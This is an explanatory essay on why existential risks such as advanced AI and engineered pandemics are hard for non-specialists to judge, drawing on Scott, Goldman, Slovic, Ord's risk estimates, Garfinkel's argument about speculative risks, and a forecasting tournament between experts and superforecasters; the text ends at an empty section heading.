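# Existential risks that outsiders cannot easily judge, and the attention they receive

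## What makes a risk hard for outsiders to judge, and how attention is measured

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), and distinguished such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens are among the most discussed candidates and among the hardest for non-specialists to evaluate. Most of the people who decide how much worry or money such risks receive (voters, editors, legislators, donors) are non-specialists.

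The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that extinction is an existential catastrophe only if it comes early. Humanity will die out at some point in any case, she notes, if only with the heat death of the universe. An existential catastrophe also need not kill anyone. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes permanent stagnation, for example under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

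Probability in this literature usually means credence, which is how likely a person considers a claim to be, given what they know. In Bostrom's example, a traveller who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave should treat the cave as unsafe, even if it later turns out to be empty.

### Legibility

A risk is legible if a person without specialist knowledge can easily understand and evaluate it, and illegible if that is hard. Legibility is a matter of degree. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) called legibility a central problem of statecraft. Premodern officials knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings or even identities. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers gave them information they could understand from the centre.

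*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott's essay condensing the book, gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road. People in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and people in four other towns use that name for their own roads to Durham. Locals don't get lost, but an ambulance dispatcher asked to send help to "the Durham Road" wouldn't know which road was meant, which is why state maps call the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77.

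Scott's outsider is an official, whereas the outsider to an existential risk may be anyone who has to form a view without the training to check it. Much of his account still applies. A stranger who cannot read the landscape needs what Scott calls a "local tracker", who can easily manipulate a stranger with no other guide. Scott also warned that officials lose a great deal when they simplify. Eighteenth-century foresters in Prussia and Saxony reduced forests to quantities of saleable timber, then planted forests to match, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century before the soil was depleted. A figure such as "a 10% chance of extinction this century" is similarly legible, but it omits most of the reasoning that produced it.

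### Four sources of difficulty

Some risks are hard for outsiders to judge because doing so takes specialist knowledge. For example, to judge whether a safety test would catch an AI model that behaves well only during tests, an outsider needs to understand a good deal about how developers train and test AI models.

Some risks are hard to judge because they have no past cases. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids from the record of earlier impacts, but nobody can work out a rate for AI systems escaping human control and ending civilisations, because no such record exists. Bostrom describes the new technological risks as threats that humanity has "no track record of surviving".

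Experts may also disagree about more than the numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning that speakers offer about AI risk, found three speakers who argued that failures of AI safety are irreversible. Two speakers argued that fiction and culture, rather than any rational assessment, had taught the public to fear AI. A listener cannot sensibly choose a midpoint between these positions, because the first is about the risk and the second is about the people who believe in it.

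Finally, specialists sometimes withhold details they consider an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. For example, a biologist may decide not to publish a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, and readers then lose part of the evidence that the danger is real.

These difficulties can occur separately. Judging the asteroid hazard requires specialist knowledge, but astronomers have past impacts to study and little reason to hide their methods. Advanced AI and engineered pathogens can present all four difficulties together, and each then makes the others worse. Secrecy about a method, for example, also prevents scrutiny by rival specialists that might have settled a disagreement.

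### The layperson and the two experts

An outsider who cannot judge a claim can still try to judge the people who make it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. He assumed that the layperson lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert, and so has no opinions on the subject to judge the experts by. He then examined five kinds of evidence the layperson might use. Their usefulness varies widely when the dispute is about a catastrophe that has never happened.

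The first item on Goldman's list is the arguments experts make. Much of what experts tell each other is "esoteric", meaning that a layperson cannot establish whether it is true. But a layperson can still see whether one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections standing, which is some indication of who knows more. Goldman considers this indicator delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses look better informed than they are. Laypeople can use it without waiting for a catastrophe to occur, but it has the same weakness when applied to existential risks.

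Next comes the number of other experts who agree. Goldman showed with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, why a headcount can mislead. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

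If Y would follow X equally often whether H is true or false, the likelihood ratio for Y is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose a layperson has a credence of 10% in H, then learns that an expert believes H. If the expert is three times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, the layperson's credence should rise to 25%. Agreement from a second expert, equally reliable and fully independent, would raise it to 50%, but any number of experts who merely repeat the first one's view would leave it at 25%.

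Goldman's clearest cases of independence are separate eyewitnesses and separate experiments. An unprecedented catastrophe has no eyewitnesses, and nobody can run the experiment. Experts can still be partly independent if they examine each other's reasoning and would have rejected it if it were bad. But where a field relies on a few shared arguments, agreement among many experts may be little better evidence than agreement among a few. The number of experts who hold a view is therefore weaker evidence here than in ordinary science, though it is still some evidence.

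Goldman's third kind of evidence is credentials, together with other experts' ratings of the two contenders. He treats credentials as another form of agreement, because universities certify candidates who have mastered what the certifiers already consider fundamental. A doctorate in virology or machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands viruses or learning algorithms. Forecasts of catastrophe draw on that knowledge, but universities do not certify the forecasts themselves.

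Evidence of interests and biases holds up best, because a layperson can find out who pays whom without waiting for a disaster. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI, however, there are interests on every side. A company may gain by playing down the danger of its product or by making the product seem formidable, and a safety researcher's job may depend on the danger being real. Goldman acknowledges that interests help a layperson choose between two experts only when one expert's are clearly worse than the other's, and that a bias shared by a whole field is very hard for a novice to detect.

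Goldman considers an expert's past track record perhaps the best source of evidence for outsiders. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can evaluate it today, but anyone there on that date can check it by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown expertise to people who lack it. Track record is the one source that fails outright for extinction, because no one would survive to confirm that the prediction was correct.

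Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about which expert is right. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 82% on the first estimate and about 99.8% on the second, so a layperson who began with even credence in the two experts should end at about 55% for the second. The experts' records on nearer questions, such as how fast AI systems improve or how often laboratories have accidents, would be better evidence, but they cannot establish whether skill at these questions carries over to predicting the final catastrophe. The lack of a track record on catastrophes also weakens credentials as evidence, because Goldman's grounds for trusting a trained expert depend partly on teachers who proved themselves by results.

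### Dread and unfamiliarity

Few people go through anything like Goldman's procedure before they decide what to fear. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes what they respond to instead. In earlier studies, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had asked groups of people, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate 30 hazards on qualities such as novelty, voluntariness and controllability. Hazards that people saw as uncontrollable also tended to seem catastrophic and fatal, and Slovic called this cluster of ratings dread. A second cluster, which he called unknown risk, covers hazards that are unfamiliar, new to science and slow to show their effects.

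Across all 30 hazards, people judged an activity riskier the more they dreaded it and the more likely they thought a mishap was to kill, with dread mattering most. They rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but the same raters found them familiar and much less risky.

On this evidence, a runaway AI or an engineered plague should frighten people badly, since either would be uncontrollable, catastrophic and new. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, also lists difficulty of understanding as itself a cause of fear. Risks that outsiders cannot easily judge may therefore receive too much concern if a vivid picture of the disaster is in circulation and no one can check it. They may just as easily receive too little if people have no picture of the disaster at all, because people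 need something specific to dread. Slovic's raters were responding to hazards that a researcher had put in front of them, so their answers don't show how often they thought about those hazards on other days.

### Four measures of attention

Anyone who claims that a risk gets too much or too little attention needs to specify the kind of attention. The word can mean at least four things: news coverage, the concern people express when a survey asks about the risk, the priority they give it when a survey does not mention it, and the money and labour that institutions spend on it.

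News coverage follows events. When a catastrophe has not happened, journalists write about related product launches, warnings and disputes instead, so coverage can double in a month while the danger stays the same.

People can easily express concern about a risk in a survey, because the survey raises the subject and agreeing that it is serious commits them to nothing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports one such survey, taken before and after a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about AI. The audience members' median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Estimates tended to shift more among people who had been less familiar with the subject (a correlation of −0.38). The study interprets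 the change as a real revision of belief, because people whose estimates rose also tended to grow more confident. That may be right, but the audience for a talk on AI risk is not a representative sample of the public, and estimates whose median moved by 20 points in one sitting could presumably move again after another talk.

Asking people to name their top priority without prompting is a much harder test of attention than asking about a specific risk, because the risk has to displace something else. If everyone in a country ranked extinction from AI as their fifth-greatest worry, a survey that asked "How concerned are you about AI?" would show that everyone was concerned, but nobody would name it in a survey that asked for the single most important problem.

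Money and labour depend on fewer people than public attention does. A foundation can double the funds for research on pandemic prevention without any news coverage or change in public opinion. Budgets also lag because training researchers takes years, and they depend on what there is to fund. A legislature that is worried about a risk may spend nothing on it because nobody has proposed a credible programme. The public may therefore know about a risk that has no funding, or be unaware of one that is well funded.

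### Two yardsticks of proportion

Whether attention to a risk is proportionate depends on how the risk's importance is measured. One measure is expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. By this measure, attention is proportionate when each risk's share of attention equals its share of the total expected loss. Another measure is how much good one more dollar or researcher would do. By this measure, attention is allocated correctly when moving a dollar from one risk to another would no longer improve anything.

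The two can rank a pair of risks in opposite orders. In the invented example below, each catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss | 160 million lives | 16 million lives |
| Share of the combined expected loss | 91% | 9% |
| Present spending per year | $90 million | $10 million |
| Cut in the chance of extinction from the next $10 million | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.002 percentage points |
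| Expected lives saved by the next $10 million | 40,000 | 160,000 |

Risk A has ten times the expected loss of risk B, and current spending is split almost exactly in that proportion. But the next $10 million would do four times as much good if spent on risk B. Perhaps the best projects on risk A are already funded, or nobody knows what would help, while nobody has funded some simple safeguard against risk B. A critic who says risk B is neglected and a defender who says spending is proportionate can therefore both be right about this table.

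Expected loss also depends on whose lives count. A pandemic with a 10% chance of killing 800 million people, after which humanity recovers, has an expected loss of 80 million lives, five times that of risk B. Bostrom would also count future people. He estimates that the Earth could support at least 10^16 (ten million billion) more human lives, assuming it stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at a time. If those lives are included, risk B has an expected loss of 20 trillion lives, about 250,000 times that of the pandemic. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Someone who gives future people little or no weight will reach a quite different view of which risks deserve attention, even if they accept the same probabilities.

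Both measures are less reliable when a risk is hard for outsiders to judge. The 2% and 0.2% in the table are assumed, whereas real estimates, such as those the philosopher Toby Ord gives in *The Precipice*, rest on judgment that outsiders cannot easily check. The value of the next unit of effort is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how much a given project would change a probability that is itself disputed.

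### Price's principle

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this principle, outsiders get the burden of proof wrong if they set a risk aside until somebody can check its probability.

The larger the threatened loss, the less probable a disaster needs to be for a warning to be worth investigating. An inquiry is worthwhile if the probability of disaster, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the good that the same resources could do elsewhere. Suppose those resources could have saved 80 lives. The inquiry is then worthwhile at any probability above one in ten if the disaster would kill 800 people, and above one in 100 million if it would kill 8 billion.

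Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the contractor Thiokol had warned that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters, but managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to be working to a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit, that a technology that might threaten 8 billion people should be no riskier than commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He concedes that major figures are on both sides of the argument about AI. But he thinks those who want to dismiss the risk have much more to prove, as a prosecutor does, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than a false alarm.

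Bostrom gives another reason to distrust confident dismissals, which is that the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of some disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and that the real chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the expert's figure.

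One objection is that a bar this low admits any claim that is frightening enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always name a reward big enough to outweigh the doubt. Someone predicting a catastrophe can do the same by naming a bigger loss. If the threatened loss is 10^16 lives instead of 8 billion, the bar in the arithmetic above drops below one in 100 trillion, and hardly any claim is improbable enough to fall below it. The objection is therefore strongest against people who count future generations in full.

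Price grants that the objection is reasonable but replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities AI experts claim are far from tiny. The second reply is right that a 5% chance of disaster requires no special reasoning about tiny probabilities, but a mugger can also claim 5%. A leading AI researcher differs from the mugger in expertise, which an outsider has to establish from Goldman's other kinds of evidence because there is no track record. Price's principle is persuasive as a reason to investigate warnings from people whose expertise has been established in some other way, but it does not help an outsider identify those people.

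A threshold of one in 100 million for investigating a risk also does not determine how much attention the risk deserves once the investigation begins. Dangers with a 1% and a 0.001% chance of killing everyone both clear that threshold easily, although the expected loss from the first is a thousand times that from the second.

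## Toby Ord's table of existential risks: why the least analysable rank highest

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of how likely various dangers are to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Few people had tried to estimate the whole range before. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA wrote that the closest earlier source he knew of was a survey done twelve years earlier, which omitted several of the risks.

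| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord puts the total risk at one in six, or about 17%. *Critical Review of The Precipice* points out that AI alone accounts for about ten of those percentage points. Ord warns that the figures show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA thought even that claimed too much precision for such a subject. Errors that large could change the order at the top, since AI at 1 in 30 would only tie with engineered pandemics, but they would not close the gap between the first four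 risks in the table and the rest. If the true figures were 1 in 30 for AI and about 1 in 330 for climate change, AI would still be eleven times as dangerous.

The risks near the top of the table are also the hardest to study. Nobody can study an unforeseen risk, yet Ord considers such risks, taken together, about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His "other" category includes nanotechnology, aliens and microbes brought back from other planets. He calls the case for AI risk "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". New technologies may be both the most dangerous and the hardest to study. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) offers another explanation, which would produce a similar ranking even if all the risks had looked equally bad at the start.

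### Garfinkel's argument

Garfinkel imagines someone who has just heard of several possible threats to human survival and thought a little about each. He suggests that, for a few of these threats, it is reasonable to start with a credence of around 10% that the threat would lead to existential catastrophe by default. This person should also think it about 90% likely that a much clearer view of any one threat would be reassuring. But researchers can get a clearer view of only some threats. The person's credence will probably fall for those threats and stay near 10% for the rest. After years of research, the threats ranked highest will therefore tend to be the ones nobody could analyse.

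Garfinkel mainly contrasts climate change with AI. Climate researchers have reasonably reliable models, evidence about the effects of large temperature changes in the past, and exact concepts such as temperature and sea level. In 2022, Garfinkel found that people assessing AI risk had to rely on rough analogies and on abstract arguments about ambiguous concepts such as "intelligence" and "objectives". They could observe existing AI systems, such as those that played video games, but future systems would probably be very different. Their only precedent was the evolution of human intelligence, which differs from AI development in many ways. Even if AI posed very little danger, he wrote, it is hard to see how anyone could become really confident of that.

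MichaelA distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe, ranging from a system that seizes power for itself to one that faithfully serves a malicious owner, and could not work out which of them Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the leading AI systems had changed from game-playing agents to language models since he wrote *The Precipice*. The threat scenario he had focused on, in which an AI agent seizes control, did not directly apply to the new systems, although he expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of them.

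### The arithmetic for two risks

Suppose researchers initially estimate two risks at 10% each but can analyse only one of them. The analysis has a 90% chance of lowering their estimate of that risk to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%.

| | Credence before | If analysis reassures (90% likely) | If analysis alarms (10% likely) | Average credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysable risk | 10% | 1% | 91% | 10% |
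| Unanalysable risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two risks looked identical at the start, but nine times out of ten, the one that can't be analysed ends up looking ten times as serious as the other.

The average in the last column has to equal the starting credence, because people who expect their future credence to be lower on average already have reason to lower it today (Gregory Lewis, *Rational predictions often update predictably*, 2023). This rule applies only to the average, so rises and falls need not be equally likely. In the table, a fall is nine times as likely as a rise, but the rise would be nine times as large.

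Lewis's example is a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election in January 2022. Good news for Macron might raise the figure to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. These changes balance if good news is twice as likely as bad, which is plausible when Macron is the favourite. The forecaster can therefore expect to raise the estimate most of the time without having set it too low. Lewis first published the post in May 2022, and it partly inspired Garfinkel's two weeks later.

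Now suppose researchers will one day be able to analyse the second risk too. People who hold the 10% credence can predict with 90% confidence that they will end up looking over-worried. They would still be wrong to cut it to 1% today, because that would ignore the one-in-ten chance that the analysis shows the danger is real. Garfinkel therefore considers it coherent to believe that clearer thinking would probably show AI is not a far bigger danger than the other risks, and still to concentrate on AI until such clarity is available.

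This effect alone could explain why Ord rates AI in his table as a hundred times as dangerous as climate change. For example, both estimates might have started at 10%, and analysis might then have lowered the one for climate change to 0.1%. Garfinkel makes the more cautious claim that the difficulty of analysing AI risk might largely explain why people who work on existential risk are particularly worried about AI.

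Ord's 2024 talk gives an example of analysis lowering an estimate of risk. When he wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, thought doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. That left about a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C of warming, which accounted for much of the existential risk. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C, and Ord concluded that the risk from climate change had fallen.

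Ord also attributed the lower climate risk to humanity cutting its emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Garfinkel's argument applies only to the improved knowledge, because lower emissions reduce the danger itself. However, better knowledge is not always reassuring. A commenter on *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC now also expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, which might cancel out the good news. Ord described five years of dramatic change in AI but still saw no clear direction for the overall risk.

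### Telling caution from bias

People who raise false alarms are not necessarily biased. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that overpopulation would soon lead to catastrophe. Garfinkel says we can now see it was not a major risk, but he thinks someone who had just heard of *The Population Bomb*, the book that popularised the fear, might reasonably have given it a probability of about 10%. In the podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad counts early fears about self-replicating nanotechnology as another failed warning, and holds it against people who now warn about AI.

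Lewis would check such people's calibration by seeing whether about one in ten of the claims they held at 10% turned out to be true. That takes a track record over many questions, and there are very few existential risks to count. Garfinkel lists six threats that might seem serious on limited evidence: nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or resource depletion. If each had an independent 10% chance of being a major risk, the chance that all six were false alarms would be 53%, compared with 94% if each had a 1% chance. Six false alarms would therefore favour 1% over 10% by less than two to one.

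People who dismiss every warning can also look like better forecasters than they are. Suppose that ten risks each deserve a credence of 10%, and one proves to be real. A sceptic who gave every risk 1% would have been closer to the truth on nine of the ten than someone who gave each 10%. But the sceptic's one large miss would outweigh those nine small successes in the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error that averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. The sceptic would score 0.098 and the other forecaster 0.090, where lower is better.

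Another explanation of the ranking does imply that the top estimates are too high. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When someone ranks estimates that contain random errors, the highest places tend to go to overestimates, particularly of the most uncertain items. For example, twenty risks might all have a true probability of 1%. Ten are well studied, and their estimates are wrong by a factor of two, half too high and half too low. The other ten are speculative, and their estimates are wrong by a factor of ten in the same way. The top five places will all go to speculative risks with estimates of 10%.

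If Garfinkel is right, 10% is the right figure for AI until someone learns more, but if the optimizer's curse is responsible, the figure is already too high. People can avoid the curse by adjusting their raw estimates for likely errors before ranking them. A credence that properly reflects all of a person's uncertainty, as in Garfinkel's example, already includes that adjustment. It is very difficult for outsiders to tell whether Ord's figures include it. The 50,000 in titotal's title comes from a model that its author says is not rigorous, and the result of any such model depends heavily on the assumed size of the errors.

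### Whether 10% is the right place to start

Much of the disagreement in the comments on Garfinkel's post was about the starting figure. One commenter wrote that many things could provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat", and that about 99% of them would later seem implausible. Suppose the credence falls to 1% in those cases and rises to 100% in the rest. The starting credence should then be at most

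0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%.

Garfinkel's argument is considerably weaker if the initial estimate of each risk is lower, such as 2%. Analysis would then usually reduce the estimate to 1%, so an unanalysable risk would look only twice as serious as an analysed one, instead of ten times. A lower initial estimate would also leave part of Ord's ranking unexplained. Analysis could have reduced the estimate for climate change from 2% to 0.1%, but the estimate for AI would have had to rise from 2% to 10%, and something specific to AI would have to explain the rise.

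Garfinkel agrees that most scares, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, deserve less than 1% at first. He reserves 10% for only the most plausible threats. The commenter also accepted that a credence could easily reach 10% if many people who had thought hard about a threat were still worried. That is reasonable, although their agreement counts for less if they all rely on the same few arguments, as Goldman's analysis of expert testimony implies. Deciding which threats are the most plausible also takes judgment that outsiders can't easily check.

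Being hard to analyse cannot by itself raise people's credence in a risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* mentions that governments don't worry much about extinction from an alien invasion. That risk would also be hard to analyse, but few people start with a credence anywhere near 10%. Garfinkel's argument explains why a credence that starts high stays high, so the high starting point needs a separate explanation.

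Garfinkel illustrated this with slot machines, in reply to a commenter who had argued that uncertain risks deserve more study but no extra fear. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and the player starts out 90% confident that any given machine never pays. The player can pull the levers but cannot see the payouts. One machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and find out which type it is. Another has no identifying marks. Most likely, the player soon learns that the first machine is worthless and still gives the second a 10% chance of paying. The player should then keep pulling the second lever, and should also be more optimistic about that machine than about the first.

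Another participant objected that a player with enough machines would eventually find one that was certain to pay and then forget about the unmarked one. Garfinkel replied that his story does require a very limited number of machines. With three identifiable machines, each with a 10% chance of paying, there is a 27% chance that at least one pays. With thirty, the chance is 96%. The argument is therefore plausible for about six threats but would fail for hundreds that all started at 10%.

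The slot machines also show why research would be valuable. Suppose a pull costs $5 and a paying machine returns $100. Pulling the unmarked lever gains $5 on average. A player who could find out the machine's type first would pull only if it paid, and would gain $9.50 on average, so the information is worth up to $4.50 per pull. Garfinkel has called for more such analysis of AI risk. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he said he would want the arguments to be much better analysed before he felt comfortable telling people to drop other good work to focus on AI.

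### Priors and the power of a technology

A person's prior, meaning how likely they think something is before they consider the detailed evidence, matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose we would be twice as likely to see the evidence we have about AI if the danger were major as if it were minor. Someone who started at 50% should then move to 67%, and someone who started at 1% should move to about 2%. Strong evidence would bring them much closer together. If we were instead a hundred times as likely to see the evidence if the danger were minor, they would end at about 1% and 0.01%, and both would think a major danger very unlikely.

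Garfinkel suspects that some people who are very worried about AI start with a prior near 50%. They sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though others had to produce evidence to bring the figure down. He starts with a low prior and expects others to give him reasons to raise it. He sees no clear way to determine the right prior, so he isn't surprised that estimates vary so widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Thorstad, who also doubts the case for existentially catastrophic pandemics, says he calls a claim extraordinary when he finds it implausible, and if someone asks him why, "we're mostly back to priors".

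*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that these forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. Garfinkel's argument partly supports this conclusion. If someone started with a credence of 10% and analysis never moved it, the figure mainly reflects that starting point. But a government that responds by ignoring the risk is treating it as very small, and it has no better evidence for that estimate.

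The most important challenge to Garfinkel's account came from a commenter who thought AI should not start with the same prior as the other risks. The commenter argued that researchers may know little about how AI could cause extinction, but they can still estimate how powerful it will become, and that it is worrying in itself if AI systems more powerful than humans could plausibly arrive within the next century. The commenter was unsure what prior to use for a technology that powerful, but suggested that 50% might not be unreasonable.

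If the commenter is right, AI ranks first partly because it is powerful, and not just because it is hard to analyse. A technology's power is relevant evidence, since one too weak to overcome human resistance would be much less likely to end humanity. But it does not show that 50% is the right figure. Suppose two people both see a 40% chance that AI this powerful will arrive. If it does, one expects a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other 5%. Their overall estimates are then 20% and 2%, and the difference comes from a prior that neither can easily justify to the other.

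### People who find the existing arguments decisive

Garfinkel's argument is for people who find the existing analysis suggestive but far from clear-cut. He makes an exception for those who think the available arguments already show, strongly or almost decisively, that AI progress leads to extinction by default. If someone has a 90% credence in that conclusion, their worry doesn't come from a lack of clarity, and they should expect analysis good enough to settle the question to increase their worry nine times out of ten.

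In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) observes that whenever a company releases an impressive new model, many people who were not worried about AI become much more worried. He accepts that this can be reasonable if progress was faster than they had expected, or if they got other unexpected evidence, such as experts quitting their jobs. But people who can foresee becoming more worried should be more worried already. Suppose someone has a credence of 1% today and expects a 50% chance of seeing a model that would raise it to 10%. By Lewis's rule, today's credence should be at least 5%.

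This is compatible with Garfinkel's argument. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can think that analysis will probably lower their estimate, as long as a small chance of a much larger rise balances the likely fall. Carlsmith is criticising people who can foresee becoming more worried on average but have not already raised their estimates.

### Specialists' rankings and other kinds of attention

Garfinkel's argument is about people who have examined several threats and come to think that the ones they could analyse are less likely than they first believed. It may help to explain the rankings of Ord and other specialists, though superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) tend to give lower figures than specialists do. It can't explain news coverage or public opinion, because few journalists or voters have done this.

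Ord attributes the rise in public concern about AI to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, followed by Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 in early 2023, which showed the public how much AI had progressed. People were reacting to systems they could use themselves. AI risk was about as hard to analyse the month before ChatGPT came out, so that difficulty cannot explain the timing of the rise.

Funding does not simply follow specialists' estimates of risk either. In the 2024 talk, Ord said that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a likely new arms race. Over the same period, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding it, and some experts had to leave the field.

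Specialists can also successfully analyse a risk that the public cannot easily judge. Few voters could check the IPCC's new estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, but specialists could, and Ord became less worried about climate change as a result. Voters who had not heard of the estimate, or did not trust the IPCC, would have had no reason to worry less.

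## The forecasting tournament in which experts and generalists failed to agree

Ord's table records one person's judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried to improve on individual judgment by having experts and superforecasters argue for four months, with money at stake. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

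Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for being right, which doesn't help much with a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. The institute therefore mixed long-range questions with ones that would resolve within a few years. It also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Participants went through four stages, working in teams and commenting on each other's reasoning online.

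The institute gave the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For AI and nuclear war, the experts in the table are specialists in the risk being forecast.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
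| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord had instead estimated that engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, a category that also includes outcomes short of extinction.

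The institute describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so at least part of the disagreement seems to be about unprecedented disasters in general.

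### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Several of them blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded. The same person never got to know their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex subjects. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

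Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They write that it would be puzzling if participants were methodically revising their credences by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them in their lifetimes. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

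### Looking for the source of the disagreement

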